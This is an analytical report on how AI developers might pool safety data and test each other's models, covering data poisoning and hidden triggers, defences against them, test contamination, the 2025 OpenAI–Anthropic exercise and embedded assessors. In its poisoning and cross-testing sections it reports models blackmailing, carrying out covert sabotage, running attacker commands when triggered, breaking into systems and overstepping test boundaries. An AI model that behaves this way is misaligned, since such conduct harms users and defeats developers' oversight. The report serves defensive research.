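Neither filter worked against the hidden preferences. Draganov and colleagues gave the reviewing model a full description of the attack and its target, which no real defender would have, and it still removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned cases. They trained GPT-4.1 on the remaining pro-Reagan data and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite. It named Reagan in 64% of its answers, compared with 80% when the researchers had removed a tenth of the data at random. Having another model reword every answer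 in the training data lowered the figure only to 60%. The attack succeeded against 11 defences applied only to the data, although one of them, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, stopped the pro-Stalin version in GPT-4.1 Mini.

The poisoned answers came from Gemma, a Google model, but they also worked on models from OpenAI, Ai2, Meta and Alibaba. So unlike most traits in the subliminal learning experiments, a bias deliberately planted in B's answers could reach A's model. Draganov and colleagues thought the answers looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Their datasets also consisted of very short answers, which wouldn't suit every safety dataset.

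### Why contributions should stay separate

If an attacker can change a fixed fraction of a single dataset, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal classifier, however large the dataset is. But Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate if contributors supply the data in separate batches, the attacker controls fewer than half of the batches, and each batch is large enough. This holds even if the attacker can alter those batches in any way and knows everything about the others.

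The method measures the distance between every two contributors' datasets as the largest difference in error rate that any classifier under consideration would have between them. The learner keeps a contributor's data if they are close to those of at least half of the other contributors, then trains on all the data it kept. Honest contributors' data pass because they resemble one another. A dishonest contributor's data can pass only if they are close to those of at least one honest contributor, which limits the damage they can do.

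This comparison requires knowing which contributor supplied each example, and merging the data destroys that information. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges all the data and ignores its sources can fail no matter how much data it has. If one contributor in six is corrupt, then on some tasks that a perfect classifier could solve, this learner has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above 2.5%.

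Keeping the sources separate doesn't make cooperation worthwhile in every case. If chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, and minor terms are left out, the paper's limit on the learner's excess error, relative to the limit for one honest contributor working alone, is about:

1/√k + 3α

Here k is the number of honest contributors and α is the corrupt share. A result below 1 means the pool offers a better guarantee than working alone.

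| Contributors | Corrupt contributors | Limit relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.55 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real pool could do much better. But with six developers, one saboteur would eliminate nearly all the guaranteed benefit. A and B on their own get no protection, because saboteurs must be fewer than half of the contributors, which with two contributors means none.

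Like the rules that reward honest data, the proof requires all honest contributors to draw their cases from the same distribution. Suppose B joins five developers that each have A's mix of languages. A classifier that is always right in English and always wrong in other languages would have an error rate of 10% on the others' data and 60% on B's. The distance between B and each of the others is therefore at least 50 percentage points, although nobody has manipulated anything. The method would probably reject B, even though B is the contributor the pool most needs.

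Comparing contributors within a single category would again help only where several of them have such cases. Konstantinov and colleagues also cite work by Qiao on honest contributors that apply the same labelling rule to different prompts. In that setting, each contributor can still learn a good classifier for its own prompts, but nobody can reliably learn one classifier that suits them all. This is mildly encouraging for A and B, since each wants to train its own model, but it doesn't help if their policies label the same prompt differently.

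### When competitors gain from distortion

Konstantinov and colleagues treat the attacker as someone who will do anything to cause harm. A competitor is more selective, because it wants a good model for itself and bad ones for its rivals. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a competitor would do.

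In their simplest model, several companies want to estimate the same average. Each sends its own estimate to a server, which returns the average of all the estimates. A company's reward is:

average squared error of the others − λ × its own squared error

The number λ measures how much the company cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' mistakes. A company that distorts its estimate knows by how much, so it can subtract the distortion from the server's answer and lose no accuracy, but its rivals can't. As long as they give the shared answer any weight, the company always benefits from distorting more, so the model has no stable outcome in which everyone's distortion is limited. B could do something similar in a pool of cases by altering the data it shares and training on its own clean copy.

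Dorner and colleagues propose a fine of C times the squared distance between a company's estimate and the average of all the estimates. The other companies share the fine. With N companies, honesty is stable if:

C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

C has to be above about 0.04 for six companies and above 0.33 for three. No fine is large enough for two companies, because both are always equally far from their average and would pay each other the same amount. In larger groups, honest companies pay nothing on average. They also do better than they would alone unless they care much more about hurting their rivals than about their own accuracy. With six companies, λ only has to be above 0.24.

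The researchers also tested fines in simulations with small neural networks that learned to recognise handwriting or the sentiment of tweets. A third of the participants could add random noise to their updates. Without fines, they benefited from adding noise, but with large enough fines, they did best when they added almost none.

If the companies can't exchange money, the server can instead add noise to the answer it sends to a company whose estimate looks suspicious. The researchers found an error in their proof for this method while using a language model to help translate their results into a form a computer could check, and a revised version of the paper corrects it. The method works only if every company relies at least a little on the shared answer. The noise doesn't hurt a company that ignores the answer, so that company can distort its estimate without limit, and the threat of a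 worse model would not deter a member that joined the pool only to do damage.

Honest members with unusual data would also pay fines. In the model, companies' true averages can differ only by chance, so no company expects to be further from the group than any other. If B joined three developers with A's mix of languages and all four truthfully reported their share of English cases, the average would be 77.5%, compared with B's 40%. B would then make a net payment of 0.125 × C to the other three.

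Neither approach protects against hidden triggers. Replacing 250 of 10,000 cases changes any classifier's error rate on that dataset by at most 2.5 percentage points and may hardly affect the averages that a fine depends on. A model that misbehaves only in response to a rare phrase can have a very low overall error rate, so it would satisfy the guarantee that Konstantinov and colleagues prove.

### Authenticated provenance and separate storage

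A provenance record is more useful if nobody can forge it. Each contributor can sign a hash of every batch with a private key, so that other members can verify who sent the batch and that nobody has changed it since. Forethought recommends that developers track everything that goes into a model in a tamper-proof way, which would prevent an attacker from adding unrecorded data. For web material, the record needs a hash of the content as well as the address, because a page can change while its address stays the same. The hash check will also fail after harmless changes, such as resizing an image.

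A signature proves where a batch came from, but not that the batch is harmless. An insider with access to the contributing developer's key can sign poisoned cases, and the developer will unknowingly sign whatever a compromised supplier has sent it. Signatures are therefore most effective against intruders who alter data after submission. They also make it harder for a rival to deny responsibility for a batch it signed.

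The pool's operators should store each contributor's data separately, even if developers combine them for training. The operators could then compare sources, limit their weight in training and withdraw one without affecting the rest. They should also record each contributor's suppliers. If four of six contributors bought their Polish labels from the same annotation firm, that firm could corrupt a majority of the sources, and the compromised data would look normal because they agreed with one another. Even with separate storage, the operators could see that the sources shared a supplier only if contributors disclosed their suppliers' names, which they may regard as trade secrets.

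### Trial training and comparisons between sources

The small trial described earlier would reveal general damage, but it is a poor test for triggers because A doesn't know which phrase to try. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for a clean model.

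The sample may also contain too little poison to have any effect. If 250 of B's 6,000 non-English cases are poisoned, a random sample of 500 will contain about 21 of them. A could find nothing wrong with the trial model and still plant a working trigger in its main model by training on the full set. A trial on a smaller model would be even less reassuring, since Hu and colleagues and Draganov and colleagues both found that larger models were more vulnerable. A should never rely only on test questions that B supplied, because B could choose ones that a model trained on its data would pass.

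Once several developers have contributed, the pool can train one model on all the data and one more for each source, leaving that source out. With six contributors, this takes seven training runs, or 21 if each is done three times. Repetition matters because results vary widely between runs. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, one 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 20.0% of requests containing the rare trigger, although the average over three runs was 10.5%.

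Comparing these models can show where a shift in values came from, if testers ask about the right subject. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models they had poisoned directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged something odd in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. An automated audit using longer conversations barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Both methods did badly when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

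The comparison can also miss poisoned data that comes from more than one source. If two contributors have each passed on enough cases from the same supplier to plant a trigger, leaving out only one of them won't remove the trigger. The pool's operators would have to leave out both, which they would think to do only if they knew about the supplier.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that auditors also examine a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This might reveal a trigger that nobody knows to test for, but Forethought lists how to reliably detect unknown triggers as an open research question.

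### Admitting data in stages

A pool could quarantine new data and use them first in models that nobody outside the company can access. If those models caused no problems for some months, the data could move to released models, and the contributor could submit larger batches. The delay would give members time to discover a break-in or a dishonest employee. It would also let them check old data with new methods, while an attacker can't revise a batch after signing it.

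Staging does little against a patient attacker, who can send ten clean batches before poisoning the eleventh, or put 50 poisoned cases in each of ten batches for a total of 500. The pool's operators therefore have to test the accumulated data as well as each new batch. The delay from staging also makes some data less useful, especially jailbreaks that attackers are already using.

Forethought suggests that a developer may need to keep the details of its filters and audits secret, since an attacker who knows them can adjust poisoned data until it passes. Secrecy is difficult when the members of a pool write the admission rules together. An independent operator could publish the general rules and keep the test questions private. It could also test its checks by having one team plant harmless triggers and another try to find them, much as Forethought proposes for research within a single company.

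### Removing a bad contribution

A pool can easily delete a contribution that it stores separately, but this doesn't undo the contribution's effect on models already trained on it. The surest remedy is to return to a version of the model that predates the contribution and repeat the later training without it. This is usually practical for safety cases, because training on them takes far less computing than pretraining. Developers would have to keep those earlier versions and a complete record of the data used to train each model.

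Even full retraining fails if some poisoned cases go unidentified, because, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, those cases will plant the trigger again. If a pool's operators find 50 poisoned cases from one source, they should therefore remove everything from that source until they know how the poison got in. For source B, that means losing 6,000 non-English cases, most of which are probably sound and hard to replace.

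Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining. Schoepf and Foster's version, designed for cases where only some of the poisoned data is known, removed more of the poison's effect than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes experiments by Pawelczyk and co-authors in which a trigger persisted after the best available unlearning methods, although it was absent from a model retrained on clean data. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type of attack, even when the model's owner knew exactly which data to remove. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can also contribute data designed to take more time and computation to unlearn.

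When developers remove a poisoned contribution, they also have to remove everything derived from it. If one developer's model wrote synthetic cases after training on another's poisoned data, those cases may have the same bias, and other developers may already have trained on them. Provenance records would therefore have to identify both the model that wrote each synthetic case and the data that model was trained on.

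While developers trace and retrain the affected models, they can restrict what those models do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on clean data, because a hidden trigger in an agent does harm only when the agent carries out an action. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would not stop a model from giving slanted advice in conversation, because that involves no command to block.

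## Sharing tests and testing each other's models

Developers can train on the same case many times, but once a model has trained on a test question, a good answer no longer indicates how it would handle a similar question it hasn't seen. Handing over tests may therefore ruin them, so some organisations share test results without sharing the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models.

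### How a test loses its value

Contamination is the presence of test questions in training data, which makes scores overstate ability. Suppose developer A's model fails 10% of developer B's safety prompts. If a quarter of the prompts leak into A's training data and the model learns the approved answers, its measured failure rate drops to 7.5%, although it still fails 10% of similar prompts from real users. A's model would then look safer than a competing model whose true failure rate is 9%.

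A can also make a test less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose A builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tries them all on the same 200 prompts. The version with the best score will probably fail only about 6% of them, by luck alone. If A releases that version and quotes its score, everyone, including A, will underestimate how often the model fails.

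Contamination often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where researchers publish their tests. Anthropic disclosed in its report on the Claude 4 models that about 250,000 transcripts from one of its safety experiments had entered the pretraining data. An early version of the model then made up details from the experiment's fictional scenarios, which Anthropic had to correct. The evaluation datasets that Frontier Model Forum members produced together carry a similar risk, since any member could train on them.

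A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for passages from the test, but this misses translations and reworded questions. In a 2023 experiment, a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4's scores on well-known tests after training on reworded questions from those tests. The usual search for matching passages didn't catch the reworded questions.

Outsiders can't search the training data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8% lower on them than on the original test. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the test. Most of the leading models showed little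 sign of this.

Another method uses the order of the questions. A tester can compare the probability that a model gives to the published order with the probabilities it gives to 99 random shuffles. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the test has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking that order first. The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

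### Keeping questions hidden

A marker string is a unique run of random characters that researchers put in every file of a test. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. This prevents accidental training on the test, but it doesn't stop a developer that wants to cheat, since anyone can delete the string. Copied excerpts may also lack it. After the Claude 4 episode, Anthropic promised to add marker strings to its transcripts.

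Test owners can also set an expiry date. Scale AI kept its arithmetic problems private but promised to publish them once open models could solve nearly all of them or by a fixed date, whichever came first. A test that expires needs replacement questions, which must be as difficult as the old ones for scores from different years to be comparable.

The AILuminate safety benchmark combines a practice test with a hidden one. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released it in December 2024. Engineers from competing companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, helped develop it. The first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Half are for practice, and MLCommons publishes about a tenth of those. It reserves the other 12,000, and the group of models that grades the answers, for the official test. Developers can use the practice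 prompts to find and fix weaknesses, and MLCommons can then test whether the fixes work on prompts the developers haven't seen.

The grades are based on how often a model gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference system built from small open models. "Good" means roughly the same rate as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times that rate. "Excellent" means the model gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. This is fewer than 12 out of 12,000, or about one per category, so the overall grade is much more reliable than a score for any single hazard.

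AILuminate is the closest existing thing to a pooled test for A and B, but it wouldn't fill their gaps. It launched in English, with French following in 2025, so a Latvian test would need new prompts and graders who know the language. The first version also consists of single prompts and answers, so it wouldn't have exposed the failures that appeared when Claude Opus 4 had tools.

A developer that runs the tested model on its own servers can see a test even if it is hidden from the public. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need privacy as much as model owners do, because outsiders can't fully trust a result if the developer could watch the test. For outside tests of GPT-5, OpenAI agreed to keep no data "where needed", but a tester has to trust OpenAI to do this. Google has tried a stronger protection. MINT Research's *Frontier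 AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in August 2026 in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the tester's prompts. The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

A third party can hold a test for several developers, but it has to be neutral in practice. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished mathematics problems that would take experts hours or days. The best models solved fewer than 2%. In December, OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

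It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement.

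Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50. If a model scored higher on the other 250 than on those 50, that would be a warning sign. But for a model scoring about 25%, the gap would have to reach roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the comparison could reveal blatant cheating but not a modest advantage.

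When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more compute, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so this result isn't good evidence of contamination. Still, other developers had good reason to object that a competitor had seen questions they hadn't. A and B could avoid such a dispute by agreeing in advance on who owns the questions, who can read them and who is paying, and by publishing those terms before any scores.

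### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies used the public API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model. Each switched off some external safety filters so that the other could test the model itself. They exchanged results before publication to prevent misunderstandings.

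The table summarises the main tests. In Anthropic's conversation tests, one Claude model played the user and another scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them.

| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret password | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | OpenAI | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
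| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Simulated conversations with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were most cautious |
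| Simulated conversations that invite flattery | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
| Modified blackmail scenario | Anthropic | o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% |

Some results show differences between models that swapping data could correct. OpenAI told models to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority, such as a message supposedly from a programme director, but often gave in when told that the rules had changed. o3 showed the reverse pattern. Claude models were also more easily fooled by requests in the past tense, such as asking how people used to promote racism. In principle, each company could have shared cases of the kind its own model handled well, but neither reported doing so.

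OpenAI also found that some good results were misleading. Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests in low-resource languages such as Guarani, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. That protection could disappear as a model's Guarani improves, so A should check whether a model can answer harmless questions in a language before counting its refusals as a success.

### What the two companies learned

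Neither company named a serious failure in its own models that its own tests had missed entirely. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It valued the unfamiliar scenarios, including tests for whistleblowing, spiritual talk and other strange behaviour, because they covered situations it didn't prioritise in its own testing. Bowman and colleagues said that OpenAI's results had taught Anthropic about limitations in its models, but didn't specify them.

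The exercise was perhaps more useful for finding faults in the tests. OpenAI's researchers read the answers to the disguised questions and found that the automatic grader had marked many safe answers as failures. This affected Claude models more because they often redirected a request instead of refusing bluntly. In one example, a landlord who disliked certain tenants asked how to hide this from applicants. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria that applied equally to everyone, and the grader marked this answer as a failure.

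Anthropic's tools had a similar problem, because Bowman and colleagues had built their test environment for Claude and it represented tool use as plain text instead of in OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often announcing an action and then not taking it. In a separate test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the models' general ability in the test setup, which also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

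Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed OpenAI's private reasoning text, and it couldn't include o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model. OpenAI had developed many of its hardest prompts by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so a Claude model could do well on them and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The tests also put models in deliberately extreme situations, so the failure rates don't predict how often users would see those failures.

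Bowman and colleagues expect exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of coordination. They suggest that publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. That would take less coordination, but it would expose the questions to contamination, as Anthropic's own transcripts had shown. Publishing the program that generates scenarios, while keeping a set of starting instructions private, might preserve more of a test's value.

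### The agreement reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently discussing a more formal arrangement in 2026. On 21 September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks on a legally binding agreement. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reported that unreleased models were excluded.

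News outlets that relayed the story disagree about what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint described the negotiations as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but relied on a summary by The AI Daily Brief. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a more detailed Korean account, places the talks early in the year. It cites a person familiar with them who said it was unclear whether the companies had reached an agreement before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies declined to comment.

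SBS's version fits the original headline best. The companies negotiated earlier in 2026, but there is no good evidence that they signed anything or were still negotiating in September. Neither appears to have announced an agreement since.

The promise not to keep data would have eased the companies' worry about distillation. But a tester needs some record of the answers to support its findings and to check later whether the other company has fixed the problem. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the promise covered the test prompts each company would have received.

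Legal risk is another possible obstacle. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk, who favours testing between competitors, as saying that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had raised a warning. That risk might make companies more cautious, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to avoid receiving the warning at all. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action on 20 September, after the heads of several AI companies publicly supported cooperation to slow development. The lawsuit may have made lawyers more nervous about any joint project, even one like cross-testing that isn't a slowdown.

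The proposed terms would also have left out the models involved in the July attack, since at least one of them was unreleased. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Musk's proposal to have competitors review models before release would help only if the review started early enough.

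### Outside assessors with access to data

Developers may show an outside assessor material that they would not show a competitor. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, unfinished versions of models, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. The table draws on ITPro's article and the longer extracts from the announcement in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

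| Assessor | Subject | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts from its training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests themselves and their results |
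| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems, with few published details |

This goes well beyond what competitors received in 2025 and what outside testers usually get. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had API access to the model, including its raw reasoning and a version without some safeguards, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before METR could publish it.

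Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to coverage gaps, because Transluce can examine which situations OpenAI's tests leave out. But it has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has six people and four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly how its access was limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable.

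Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says OpenAI chose different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

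Access to data also isn't much use without time to read it. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the July attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose conclusions were often wrong or overconfident.

An assessor could compare A's and B's datasets without either company seeing the other's. It could tell A that its Polish tests contain almost no harmless medical questions, and suggest a kind of test that neither company has. The contracts would have to allow this. Under separate confidentiality agreements with A and B, an assessor might learn that one has exactly what the other needs but be unable to tell them.

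### Choosing what to share

A developer should share only what the recipient needs to find and fix the problem. Often a test result is enough. If developer B finds that developer A's model fails 12% of Polish prompts about self-harm, B can report the rate, describe the pattern and include a few examples that it no longer needs as test questions. A can then write its own training cases, and B can keep using the rest of its test.

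| What changes hands | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The result | A description and a few examples are enough to fix the problem | The recipient can't check the measurement |
| Access to the model | The test must stay secret, or the tester has to adapt its questions to the answers | The model's owner may keep the prompts, and the tester may copy the model's answers |
| The test | The recipient has to run it many times, or on models it won't show anyone | The recipient may train on the questions or tune its model to them |

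B needs access to A's model to obtain such a result. Public API access is enough for ordinary prompts, but B should have a written promise that A won't keep or train on them. Tests that give the model tools need more care. In August 2026, OpenAI described outside cybersecurity tests in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. In one, a testing company meant to isolate the models but accidentally gave them internet access. A should therefore inspect B's test environment before removing any safeguards.

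B should hand over the test itself if A has to measure progress every week during training, or wants to test a model too secret to show B. Questions that take little work to write are also good ones to share, because B can easily replace them. If the evidence is in A's training data or unreleased models, an outside assessor is a better choice than either company.

B can also split its test at random. If it has 1,000 Polish prompts, for example, it can give A 500 and keep the other 500 hidden. If A's model then fails 10% of the hidden prompts but fewer than about 6% of the shared ones, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and A has probably trained on the shared prompts or tuned its model to them. That may be legitimate if the shared prompts were meant for practice, but only the hidden score then estimates how often the model fails on other Polish prompts. When B retires the hidden half,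 it can add approved answers and swap those prompts as training cases.

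## Preventing shared data from giving every developer the same blind spots

Cross-testing can reveal a failure only if one of the developers has a test for it. A shared blind spot is a failure that several developers' models have and none of their tests reveal. It may exist because no developer had the relevant cases, which pooling data can't fix. Sharing data can also create one, if training on the same cases makes the models fail in the same places. How much this second risk matters depends on how similar the models already were.

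### Gaps that developers already have in common

Developers who build datasets in similar ways tend to leave out the same things. To train a misuse classifier, for example, they need harmless and harmful answers to dangerous prompts. They often get the harmless answers from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse, and the harmful ones from a model without it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, and found that answers to harmful prompts were almost always labelled harmless if they contained a refusal. A classifier trained on either set can learn to treat an answer as harmless because it apologises, even if it then gives the dangerous instructions. Merging the two sets would not fix this, because both have the same flaw.

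Some kinds of prompt are rare in more than one dataset. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) searched two of Ai2's public preference datasets for prompts with features of a dialect and found them in 0.81% of one and 0.64% of the other. Models can also have the same gaps in knowledge. When *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems, the models differed in accuracy but tended to make the same kinds of mistake.

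### How two better models can make a worse pair

Suppose A screens requests with its own misuse classifier and then with B's, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here p is each classifier's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and if ρ is 1, both classifiers miss exactly the same requests. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, 5.5% of dangerous requests get past both.

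Now suppose that A and B swap cases and each classifier's miss rate falls to 6%.

| Situation | Each misses | Correlation | Both miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, independent | 10% | 0 | 1% | 19% |
| Before the swap, correlated | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| After the swap | 6% | 0.5 | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| After the swap, nearly identical | 6% | 0.9 | 5.4% | 6.6% |

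If the two classifiers' misses were independent before the swap, the pair becomes a weaker check if their correlation rises above about 0.11, even though both classifiers have improved. If the correlation was already 0.5, it would have to rise above about 0.91 to cancel the benefit. A and B therefore need to know how correlated their misses already are to judge whether a swap would weaken the pair.

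More models don't necessarily solve the problem. If N equally accurate models have a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their judgements is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Six models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more such models would never raise that number above two. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a simulated market of ten was no more accurate than a single copy.

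### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

The usual worry about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, is that one unexpected fault would affect all of them at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse when nothing unexpected happens, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

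In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

If two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on the list. With its own ranking, it would often get its first choice, because the other firm would have chosen someone else. Under common assumptions about ranking errors, an independent first choice is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. The second firm also does better if the first ranks less accurately, because the first firm then leaves better applicants behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm, more accurate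 than the firms' own evaluators, that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

The result doesn't carry over directly to safety data, because developers don't compete to block an attack as firms compete to hire an applicant, but the incentive problem still applies. A and B might each get a better model from a shared pool while everyone loses an independent second opinion, and neither company would bear all the harm from that loss. Economists disagree about how much harm monoculture does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a different model of hiring and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But even if the average loss is small, it may be serious for an applicant whom every firm rejects.

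### Does shared training data make failures coincide?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether shared training data make models fail the same people in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For two classifiers that each miss 10% of requests, a correlation of 0.5 between their failures would give a ratio of 5.5.

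One experiment used datasets such as German credit records and US census responses to train a separate model for each of several predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models trained on the same people's records, and in the other, each model trained on a different random sample of the same size. The models had nearly the same error rates in both versions, but their failures generally coincided more often when they had trained on the same records.

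There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew, because large random samples from the same source resemble one another anyway. A and B don't draw from the same source, so they could lose more independence by sharing than the models in this experiment did. Bommasani and colleagues also found that failures coincided much more for individuals than for racial groups. A and B could therefore overlook shared failures if they compared only their average results for each language.

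Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Image classifiers trained from scratch on celebrity photographs had more failures in common than classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on a much wider range of images. The researchers suspect that the broader data kept the CLIP-based classifiers from learning the quirks of the photographs. If so, a varied pool might even make some shared failures less likely.

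The closest experiment to the case of A and B is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They started with models from three training runs on each of 25 mixes of pretraining data, and safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how similar the models were in which prompts worked on them.

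| What two models have in common, besides safety data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
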